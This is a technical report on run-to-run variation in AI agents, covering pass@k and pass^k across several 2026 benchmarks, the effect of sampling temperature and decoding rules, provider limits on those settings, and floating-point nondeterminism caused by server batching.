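The models in that study are much weaker than the best current ones, and fixing a reported bug is only one kind of programming. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger agents on 284 tasks of three other kinds: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Each of 14 pairings of model and harness was run three times. GPT-5.4 in Codex had the highest score, at 43.5 percent, but it solved only 29.2 percent of the tasks in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 41.9 percent and also solved 29.2 percent in all three. The share of tasks solved at least once (pass@3) was generally two to three times the share solved every time (pass^3).

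*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ratio on operations research tasks, where an agent writes a program that plans something like delivery routes or staff shifts. A solution passes if it breaks none of the rules and reaches a minimum quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in Claude Code, attempted each of the 107 tasks three times. It passed 47 at least once and 14 every time. The quality threshold probably accounts for some of the difference, since two similar plans can fall on opposite sides of it.

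*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models. Its tasks are everyday assistant work rather than programming. In one, the agent chooses a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, diet and travel time from a folder of conflicting emails and saved web pages. However, the agents work through the same loop of commands and files as coding agents do, and the five harnesses include Codex and Claude Code. The study tested 12 models in November 2026, covering 59 of the 60 pairings of model and harness. Each pairing attempted 100 tasks three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs.

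OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 62.5 percent. At a given effort level, it passed 75.1 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8 percent in all three (pass^3). Across all 59 pairings, the average score was 44.4 percent, the average pass@3 was 61.2 percent and the average pass^3 was 28.2 percent. When three runs of a task give a mixed result, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, meaning one run passes and the other fails. The disagreement rate is therefore two thirds of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3, which is 17.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 22.0 percent for the average pairing.

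Some of that disagreement comes from the grading. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and a run passed only if it met all of the task's criteria. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions graded repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The agents' true disagreement rate is therefore probably lower than these figures, but the check is too small to show by how much.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, measured a higher rate on Java programming. Their benchmark pairs each of 16 scenarios with a relaxed and an irritable simulated user, for 32 cases. They ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, five times on each case and checked the results with tests and other automatic rules. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. On average, two runs disagreed on 25.6 percent of the cases.

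That figure is probably higher than most agents would get. Podivilov and colleagues chose GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to be unstable enough to show variation. As in τ-bench, their simulated user is a language model, so the agent doesn't receive exactly the same messages in every run.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents can operate a computer, reports a result at the other extreme. In one test, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of jobs in ordinary desktop software, five times each at low reasoning effort. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none, for a disagreement rate of 1.6 percent.

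The table puts these results on a common scale. The last column is the highest disagreement rate possible at that score.

| Agent | Study | Runs per task | Score | At least one success | All successes | Disagreement rate | Maximum at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Li and colleagues | 3 | 27.1% | 43.9% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 39.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Koc and colleagues | 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
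| GLM-5.1 | Podivilov and colleagues | 5 | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% | 25.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | *cua-speedrun* | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 1.6% | 22.3% |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice, and its rounded disagreement rates differ by a factor of eleven. The effort levels and harnesses differed, but the tasks differed much more, so a disagreement rate from one benchmark is a poor predictor of how the same model will behave on another. A company that wants to know how consistent an agent is on its own code has to measure it on that code.

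Several of these studies describe their run-to-run variation as small. Koc and colleagues report a median standard deviation of 2.0 points, Li and colleagues call theirs modest, and Podivilov and colleagues report 0.94 points on a quality index that runs from 0 to 100. All three are describing averages over many tasks, which can stay steady even when results on individual tasks change between runs. For ShellBench, each score covers 300 results, so the formula above predicts a standard deviation of only 1.9 points from a disagreement rate of 22 percent. The AgentLens index is even less sensitive to these changes because the pass rate is only one of the six scores it averages. If the pass rate moves by six points and the other scores stay the same, the index moves by one.

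Two other projects repeated their runs mainly to get more reliable averages. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran eight agents five times on each of 188 tasks. The agents had to improve the documentation, error handling or style of existing code without changing its behavior. Even for the best agent, only 70.0 percent of valid outputs passed all the checks for unchanged behavior. That average doesn't show how often runs of the same task ended differently.

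*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on building 32 web applications, each over ten successive requests and three times per model. The top two models, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, scored 0.694 and 0.684 on a scale from 0 to 1. *EvoWeb* does not rank one above the other because the difference was within run-to-run variation.

Cost still keeps some of the strongest models out of comparisons of repeated runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up existing programs, ran eight of the agents in its first version three times per task, but ran the other four, including GPT-6 Astra, only once. Results varied enough between repeated runs that a single run could not rank agents whose scores were a few points apart.

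### Which tasks vary

Since the disagreement rate on a task is $2p(1-p)$, most of the variation comes from tasks that the agent solves about half the time. The AgentLens results show how many such tasks a mid-range agent can have:

| Successes in five runs | Cases, of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

The nine cases with two or three successes account for about two thirds of the disagreement between runs. A developer who wants to learn why this agent is inconsistent could start with those nine.

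Which tasks are middling depends on the agent, and a benchmark's difficulty labels can be a poor guide. Each ORAgentBench task was labeled easy, medium or hard when the benchmark was built. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 11 of the 32 easy tasks, 12 of the 41 medium ones and 10 of the 34 hard ones in some of its three runs but not all, which is around 30 percent of every group. Of the remaining tasks, it solved seven easy ones, six medium ones and only one hard one in all three runs.

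The agent mostly failed to repeat its successes on the hard tasks. The published rates correspond to 14 successes in 102 runs. The agent solved nine hard tasks once, one twice and one three times. Someone who saw only one run of each task would have seen it solve four or five hard tasks, with little reason to expect it to solve the same ones again.

Low variation can also mean consistent failure, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the weakest agent, Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, had the fewest tasks with mixed results. At its recommended temperature, it failed 71 percent of tasks in all five runs. Devstral-2 in the same harness had mixed results on slightly more tasks (27.1 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for Qwen3-32B), but it solved nearly half of its tasks in all five runs.

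Strong agents also fail some tasks consistently. GPT-6 Astra fell short of full credit in 32 of its 250 OSWorld runs, and 30 of those 32 were on the six tasks it never completed. Running it five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one success only from 87.2 to 88.0 percent.

When an agent fails a task consistently, it is often making the same mistake each time. In one SWE Atlas task, the agent has to add a function to k6, an open-source load-testing program. The function should run a piece of code once and return the stored result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function that ran the code again on every call, and failed the same hidden test in all three runs. Opus 4.7 passed the task.

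In other cases, the agent fails a requirement that has little to do with the main problem. ShellBench's restaurant task asks the agent to name the files behind its decision. Across all models, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required sources. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine runs in the Codex harness, but in one of nine in the OpenClaw harness. Its consistency on this task depended mostly on whether the harness led it to list its sources.

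Repeated failure can also point to a broken test, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Nukrai and colleagues could rule out impossible tests in EvoWeb, because each test had at least one passing run.

### Whether stronger models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues suggested that small models are often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The raw figures from ShellBench seem to support this, but they favor models with low scores, which have fewer points to lose. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the 12 models, has a pass^1 of only 18.8 percent and loses 10.3 points by pass^3, while GPT-6 Astra loses 13.7.

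A fairer comparison accounts for each model's score. Since pass^3 can't be lower than the cube of the score $p$, the largest possible drop is $p-p^3$. Dividing the actual drop by this maximum gives 0 percent for an agent that gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 100 percent for one that has the same chance of passing every task. The next table applies this calculation to the published ShellBench averages.

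| Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | Drop, in points | Share of the largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 13.7 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 14.9 | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 15.6 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 13.9 | 36% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 21.4 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 17.6 | 48% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 55% |
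| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 20.3 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 19.4 | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 16.0 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 13.6 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 10.3 | 57% |

The four strongest models lose 36 to 41 percent of the maximum possible loss, and the other eight lose 48 to 67 percent. The measure slightly favors high scorers. Success rates that vary between tasks are often modeled with a beta distribution. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, an agent that scores 40 percent loses 52 percent of the maximum under this model, and one that scores 60 percent loses 48 percent. Most of the differences in the table are larger than this gap of four percentage points.

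Comparing disagreement rates avoids this bias. The drop from pass^1 to pass^3 is the probability that one run succeeds and at least one of two others fails. It can't exceed the probability that the first run succeeds and the second fails plus the probability that the first succeeds and the third fails. That sum equals the disagreement rate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drops by 20.3 points, so its disagreement rate must be at least 20.3 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Their scores are about equally far from 50 percent, so their highest possible disagreement rates are nearly the same. GPT-6 Astra's higher score therefore doesn't fully explain its greater consistency.

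SWE Atlas shows a similar pattern among older models. Seven of the eight agents that score above 30 percent lose between 28 and 41 percent of the possible maximum, while the six weaker agents lose between 48 and 62 percent.

The eighth strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, loses 61 percent, which shows that consistency doesn't depend only on the score. It scores 31.6 percent, almost the same as the 31.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. But Sonnet 4.6 solved 41 tasks in all three runs, while Opus 4.6 solved 60. The harness is unlikely to be the main reason, because Opus 4.6 solved 65 tasks in all three runs when it used Claude Code. This pair shows the most striking difference among many possible pairs, so another three runs would probably show a smaller one.

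Harnesses can still have a large effect. Devstral-2 scored 63.5 percent in nano-agent and 34.9 percent in R2E-Gym, about equally far from 50 percent. Its five runs gave mixed results on 27.1 percent of tasks in nano-agent and 47.7 percent in R2E-Gym. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE had almost the same score as Devstral-2 but mixed results on only 37.4 percent of tasks, even though it ran at a higher temperature. DeepSWE was trained in that harness, which may have helped.

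A better harness can also raise an agent's score without making the agent dependable on more tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 38.0 percent on SWE Atlas in mini-SWE-agent and 43.5 percent in Codex, but the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose only from 82 to 83. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks it solved in some runs but not others.

These comparisons show that the strongest models have mixed results on fewer tasks than their scores alone would require, but they don't show why. A stronger model may do the same kind of work more dependably, or the benchmark may contain few tasks near the limit of the model's ability. ShellBench gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. GPT-6 Astra failed about a quarter of the tasks in all three attempts, and its score rose from 62.5 to 74.7 percent when Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated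 information. Many of its failures therefore depended on a few recurring requirements, which an agent can miss the same way every time.

Telling the explanations apart would require measuring how quickly a model's success rate falls from near 100 percent to near zero as tasks get harder. The more gradual the fall, the more tasks on any broad benchmark the model will pass on some runs and fail on others. This would require many runs of each task and an independent measure of difficulty, such as how long the task takes a skilled programmer.

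## What sampling temperature contributes

Of the four reasons why runs differ, only random sampling has a setting designed to control it, called temperature. In coding agents, lowering the temperature has had little measurable effect on how often runs agree, and for one model it sharply reduced accuracy. Many developers set it to 0 hoping to get the same output every time, and Jiang and colleagues still describe output at that setting as deterministic.

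### How the decoder picks a token

The software divides the model's score for each token, called a logit, by the temperature $T$ and converts the results into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter. If just two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by $\Delta$, the probability of the leader is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$.

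Suppose an agent's next word will be either `search` or `open`, and `search` scores 0.5 higher. The table shows how often the decoder picks `search` and how often two runs make the same choice. The last column shows how often the decoder would pick `search` if that lead were 5.

| Temperature | Picks the leader (lead of 0.5) | Two runs agree (lead of 0.5) | Picks the leader (lead of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
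| 2 | 56% | 51% | 92% |
| 1 | 62% | 53% | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ordinary settings, temperature matters mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. A coding run contains many such near-ties, so runs have many chances to differ even at a low temperature. With ten choices like the one above, two runs at temperature 0.2 would match on all ten only 22 percent of the time.

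The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so software treats that setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding.

At temperatures above 0, most software also discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer service agent that, at temperature 1, has a 63.7 percent chance of looking up the order, 20.2 percent of escalating the case, 14.2 percent of asking a question and 1.9 percent of denying the request. With k set to 2, only the first two options remain, and their probabilities rise to 75.9 and 24.1 percent. With p set to 0.9, the first three remain, because the first two add up to only 83.9 percent.

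The decoder then draws a number between 0 and 1. Without any cut, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, so it escalates on a draw of 0.70. At temperature 0.5, the agent looks up the order on any draw below 0.869, including 0.70.

These numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so if nothing else changes, a run at temperature 1 can be as repeatable as a greedy one. Fixing the seed selects one of the runs the agent could have produced, but doesn't make that run more likely to succeed.

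### Early evidence from single answers

Researchers studied temperature in code generation before agents were common. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang et al., 2025), cited by Bjarnason and colleagues, found that repeated requests produced different programs even with greedy decoding.

*Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) compared repeated attempts to repair small programs at three temperatures. The effect of temperature depended on the program. At all three temperatures, repair attempts had high success rates on some programs, such as one that counts the bits in a number, and almost always failed on others. On a third group, which included breadth-first search, success rates fell sharply as the temperature rose, and results varied widely between runs. Success rates for two programs were highest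 at the middle temperature.

*VerilogMonkey* (2025) tested two of Google's Gemini models on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With one attempt per problem, success rates at different temperatures were within 5 percent of each other. With many attempts, higher temperatures did better because the attempts were more varied. This is the standard reason for raising the temperature when a programmer can test many candidates and keep one.

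### Temperature 0 in coding agents

In the largest comparison for agents, Bjarnason and colleagues did half of their 60,000 runs at each model's recommended temperature and half at 0. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for the recommended temperature and the second is for 0. The last column is pass^5 divided by pass@1, the probability that four more runs will all succeed on a task after one has succeeded.

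| Agent | Recommended temperature | pass@1 | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points | pass^5 | Successes repeated in four more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% → 16.4% | 0.7 → 1.2 | 6.3% → 6.8% | 38% → 41% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% → 22.3% | 1.4 → 1.8 | 7.3% → 6.7% | 31% → 30% |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% → 20.4% | 1.0 → 1.0 | not plotted → 7.3% | unknown → 36% |
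| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% → 19.2% | 1.5 → 1.5 | 15.5% → 8.1% | 45% → 42% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% → 63.8% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 49.1% → 48.4% | 77% → 76% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% → 35.4% | 1.5 → 1.7 | 11.6% → 11.6% | 33% → 33% |

At temperature 0, the run-to-run standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings and didn't fall in any. That isn't enough to show that greedy decoding makes scores less stable, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.7 points measured at the higher temperature is about 0.5 to 1.3, which includes the 1.2 points measured at temperature 0.

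The last column is better evidence because it depends on whether the same tasks succeed again. It changed by about three points at most, and in both directions. The two Devstral-2 rows are a weak test because the model's recommended temperature is already 0.2. DeepSWE's temperature dropped much more, from 1.0 to 0, and the model didn't get any better at repeating its successes.

DeepSWE can look more consistent at temperature 0 by another measure, the share of tasks with mixed results in five runs. In R2E-Gym, that share fell from 37.4 to 26.3 percent. But the agent also solved far fewer tasks, which left fewer successes that other runs could fail to repeat.

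A separate experiment with a smaller model supports this finding. In *Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025), Mistral and All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands harness, tested Devstral-Small on SWE-bench Verified at four temperatures. They report only pass@k, but the disagreement rate is twice the difference between pass@2 and pass@1.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | Disagreement rate |
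|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 22.8% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 62.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 52.2% | 59.4% | 18.0% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 52.0% | 60.4% | 16.8% |

The disagreement rate was highest at the lowest temperature. The trend may be due to chance, since the first and last rows differ by only 15 tasks out of 500 (a second run solved 57 tasks that the first run had failed, compared with 42). Even so, there is no sign that a temperature near 0 made this agent more consistent.

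A higher temperature also did not raise pass@4. Rozière and colleagues call this counterintuitive because a higher temperature does raise it in competitive programming. One plausible explanation is that single answers get nearly all their variety from sampling, while an agent's runs differ even at low temperatures, so extra randomness would add little.

The best temperature for accuracy also differs between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two unnamed models as agents at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten runs at each temperature. One did best at around 0.85 to 1.0, and the other at 0.55. The second model was less sensitive to temperature, probably because its top-p and top-k limits already excluded less likely tokens.

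### Why greedy decoding can lower accuracy

DeepSWE's score fell by 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 in R2E-Gym when the temperature was set to 0. The benefit of its extra training on coding tasks also disappeared. In R2E-Gym, it scored 10.5 points higher than the original Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures but 3.1 points lower at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE solve problems. The benefit must arise within a single run, not from trying different approaches in different runs, because pass@1 counts each run separately. There are two likely explanations.

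One is a mismatch between greedy decoding and training. DeepSWE's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. Developers usually sample those attempts at a temperature of about 1, which is also the setting DeepSWE's developers recommend for the model. This training improves the average sampled run, but a greedy run follows a single path that sampling would almost never produce, so training may never have tested it.

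The most probable token can also be a poor choice even when good tokens have most of the probability. For example, an agent might have a 40 percent chance of editing a file immediately and a 20 percent chance of each of three ways to inspect the code first. If immediate edits always fail and inspection always leads to a correct fix, the agent succeeds in 60 percent of sampled runs but never with greedy decoding, which always chooses the immediate edit.

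The other explanation is that greedy decoding can make a model's text repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note. If a command fails and the most probable next step is to run it again, the agent may repeat it until the harness stops the run. Random sampling gives the agent a chance to try something else.

DeepSWE's scores fit both explanations, and counting repeated commands in its trajectories would help distinguish them. Not every model loses points at temperature 0, though. Qwen3-32B lost at most 1.6, and Devstral-2 lost none.

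### High temperatures and unlikely tokens

Temperatures well above 1 can stop an agent from working at all. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on Qwen3.5 models on SWE-bench Verified with several rules for discarding unlikely tokens. At temperature 1, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 33 to 37 of 100 tasks with every rule. At temperature 2, it solved none with the top-p or top-k rule, because its commands became garbled within a few turns.

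The cause is the number of tokens left after the cut. When ten models wrote stories, top-p with p = 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. The higher temperature spreads probability so thinly that reaching 90 percent takes most of the vocabulary. Top-k always kept about 50 tokens, even when only one or two made sense, and at temperature 2 the models often picked the poor ones.

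A newer rule, top-nσ, avoids the problem by keeping only tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. With this rule, the agent solved 51 of the 100 tasks at temperature 2. The failures therefore came from letting in unreasonable tokens, and randomness among reasonable ones did no harm.

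Widely used programs for running models differ in the order in which they apply temperature and the top-p cut. Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it after the cut. An agent can therefore behave differently in llama.cpp than in the other three at the same temperature and top-p.

At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made little difference. Roush and colleagues compared top-p with five alternatives in a test of 50 tasks with longer runs, and each pair of runs had different outcomes on 11 to 15 tasks (22 to 30 percent). Repeated runs of other agents under identical settings differ about as often. One of the five alternatives, top-nσ, usually left only one token to choose from in the story-writing test. Most of an agent's token choices can therefore stop being random without a clear change in its success rate.

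### Settings that operators can no longer change

Operators can't choose the temperature for many of the strongest models. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the API version it released on October 21, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests that include them now return an error, and developers should guide the model through prompting instead. Earlier API versions also reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 for this reason.

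OpenAI's support for temperature is less uniform. Its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes a temperature setting from 0 to 2 but states that newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may not support every parameter. EvoLink, which resells access to models, lists temperature and top-p as rejected for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's document *GPT-6 Astra* describes a reasoning effort setting with five levels, from low to max, which controls how much the model reasons, not how randomly it picks tokens.

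The Chinese company Moonshot AI also fixes some settings on its Kimi models. Kimi's *models overview* says that changing a fixed parameter returns an error, and an older version of the page lists temperature as fixed for Kimi K2.5.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher could set the temperature to 0, see no error, and publish the results as greedy when the model had used its default sampling.

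Setting a seed doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. OpenAI's reference page labels its seed parameter a beta feature and promises only a "best effort" at repeatability. Responses also include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration, so developers can tell when it changes. When OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023, its *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. Microsoft's *reproducible output*, which covers the same feature on its own service, adds that raising the limit on response length generally makes results less repeatable, even with a seed. This is a particular drawback for coding agents, which produce a lot of text.

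These restrictions also affect research. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to remove sampling as a source of variation, and they still found low consistency. But the reasoning models they tested had no temperature setting, so they ran those at the providers' defaults. Some of the differences between models on the Princeton dashboard may therefore reflect different sampling settings. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still choose the temperature, the cut and the seed.

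### Repeatable tokens and reliable results

A lower temperature makes each token more repeatable, which helps with debugging. Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy or seeded runs for testing before release and for investigating failures, because fewer random draws make it easier to see whether a new prompt or tool caused a change. They don't recommend such runs as a general rule for deployed agents.

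Even perfect repeatability wouldn't make an agent reliable. If an agent produced exactly the same run every time, its success rate on each task would be either 0 or 100 percent. There is no general reason to expect that a task it used to solve half the time would end up at 100 percent rather than 0.

If every run of a task had the same outcome, pass^k and pass@k would both equal pass@1. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, pass^5 would rise from 48.4 to 63.8 percent, and pass@5 would fall from 76.8 to 63.8 percent. An operator would know in advance which tasks the agent could do, but rerunning it after a failure would not help. The measured pass^5 was about 15 points lower because the model's output still varied between runs with greedy decoding.

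## Why results vary even at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the decoder makes no random draws, yet the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on their own servers still gave different results from run to run. One cause is that a server doesn't always compute exactly the same token scores for the same text. The scores differ by tiny rounding errors, which depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

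### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Language models usually run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format accurate to only two or three decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, and the hardware rounds any result that falls between them.

As a result, the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of 0.0078, so adding 1 produces a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If the sum starts from 1, each small number is less than half of 0.0078, so each addition rounds back down to 1. Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ always equals $a+(b+c)$, but floating-point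 addition is not.

Longer sums can be added in more orders, so they can produce more different totals. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

### From the order of addition to other users' traffic

A graphics processor (GPU) runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each performing one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most of the work is adding up long lists of numbers, which each kernel divides among the GPU's cores. The best way to divide it depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together.

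*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a list of four numbers and a GPU with two cores. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits the list between the cores to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four requests, each core has enough work with whole lists, so the kernel adds the same numbers in order, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two totals can differ in the last digit.

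Real kernels can change the division much more than this. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows part of a kernel that an AI agent wrote to process a model's stored context. For long contexts, its formula splits the work for each request into 64 parts if the request is alone, 9 in a batch of eight, and 3 in a batch of 32. Of the 83 AI-written kernels that Bao and colleagues could test for this problem, 19 gave results that depended on the batch.

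The batch size in turn depends on traffic. Servers add new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so the same request is batched with different requests each time. The number and length of those other requests, which the user can't see or control, affect the answer, but their text doesn't.

### Why thread timing is the wrong explanation

Thinking Machines disputes a common explanation that this variation comes from timing inside the GPU, where thousands of threads run at once and the order of addition depends on which finishes first. It quotes Yuan and colleagues, who give this explanation, as an example of the mistake.

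Some kernels add numbers in an order that varies with timing. They use an instruction called an atomic add, which lets each core add its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But computing a model's next token normally involves no atomic adds, because kernel designers have found fixed-order methods that are about as fast. When He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical bit for bit.

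Changing the batch size changed the result. He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million. Repeating either calculation gave the same answer every time.

A server that received the same requests at the same moments would therefore return the same answers. Its output looks random to each user because it also depends on other users' requests. The kernels lack *batch invariance*, the property that a request gets bit-identical results whatever other requests the server processes with it. Running the model on a CPU wouldn't help, because CPU kernels also adapt to the batch size.

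Thinking Machines tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

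This is strong evidence that batching caused all the variation on that server. Results from hosted services may also vary for other reasons that a test on one machine couldn't reveal, such as a mix of GPU types or a change in the model's build.

### How a rounding error changes a token

With greedy decoding, a rounding error matters only if two tokens are so nearly tied for the highest score that the error changes which one ranks first. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave `know` a probability of 49.75 percent and `have` 43.91 percent. Under a different server configuration, the same model with the same text gave `have` 46.65 percent and `know` 46.64 percent, and the answer continued differently.

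In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changes a token. They ran five small open-weight models at temperature 0 in batches of various sizes and compared each token with the one from a batch-invariant run, stopping at the first difference. On two sets of math problems and on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, batching changed 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens. In four of the five models, at least 94 percent of the changes were swaps between the model's two most likely tokens.

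These measurements also suggest that a run stays on the same path until a single near-tie between possible next tokens flips, after which every later step starts from different text. Chu and colleagues found no build-up of small errors in the model's stored internal values before the first changed token, at which point the difference jumped by a factor of 12 or more. Yuan and colleagues instead describe small errors accumulating as the model writes.

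The same mechanism affects runs at higher temperatures with a fixed seed. If the decoder picks one action for random numbers below 0.637 and another for those above it, a rounding error that moves the boundary to 0.636 changes the outcome for a draw of 0.6365. Some software also ties its random numbers to a request's position in the batch, so two runs with the same seed may get different draws. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving each request its own sequence of random numbers.

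### Numerical precision

A number format with more digits makes rounding errors smaller and flips rarer. Yuan and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, a 16-bit format that stores three more bits of precision, and with the 32-bit format FP32. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much each model's score on LiveCodeBench-Easy, a set of programming problems, varied between configurations.

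| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.31 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

*Standard deviation of the score, in percentage points.*

The first two are reasoning models, whose longer outputs contain more near-ties. On AIME'24, a math competition, the first model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is about three answers. The effect on the text was clearer. On another math benchmark, over 90 percent of this model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

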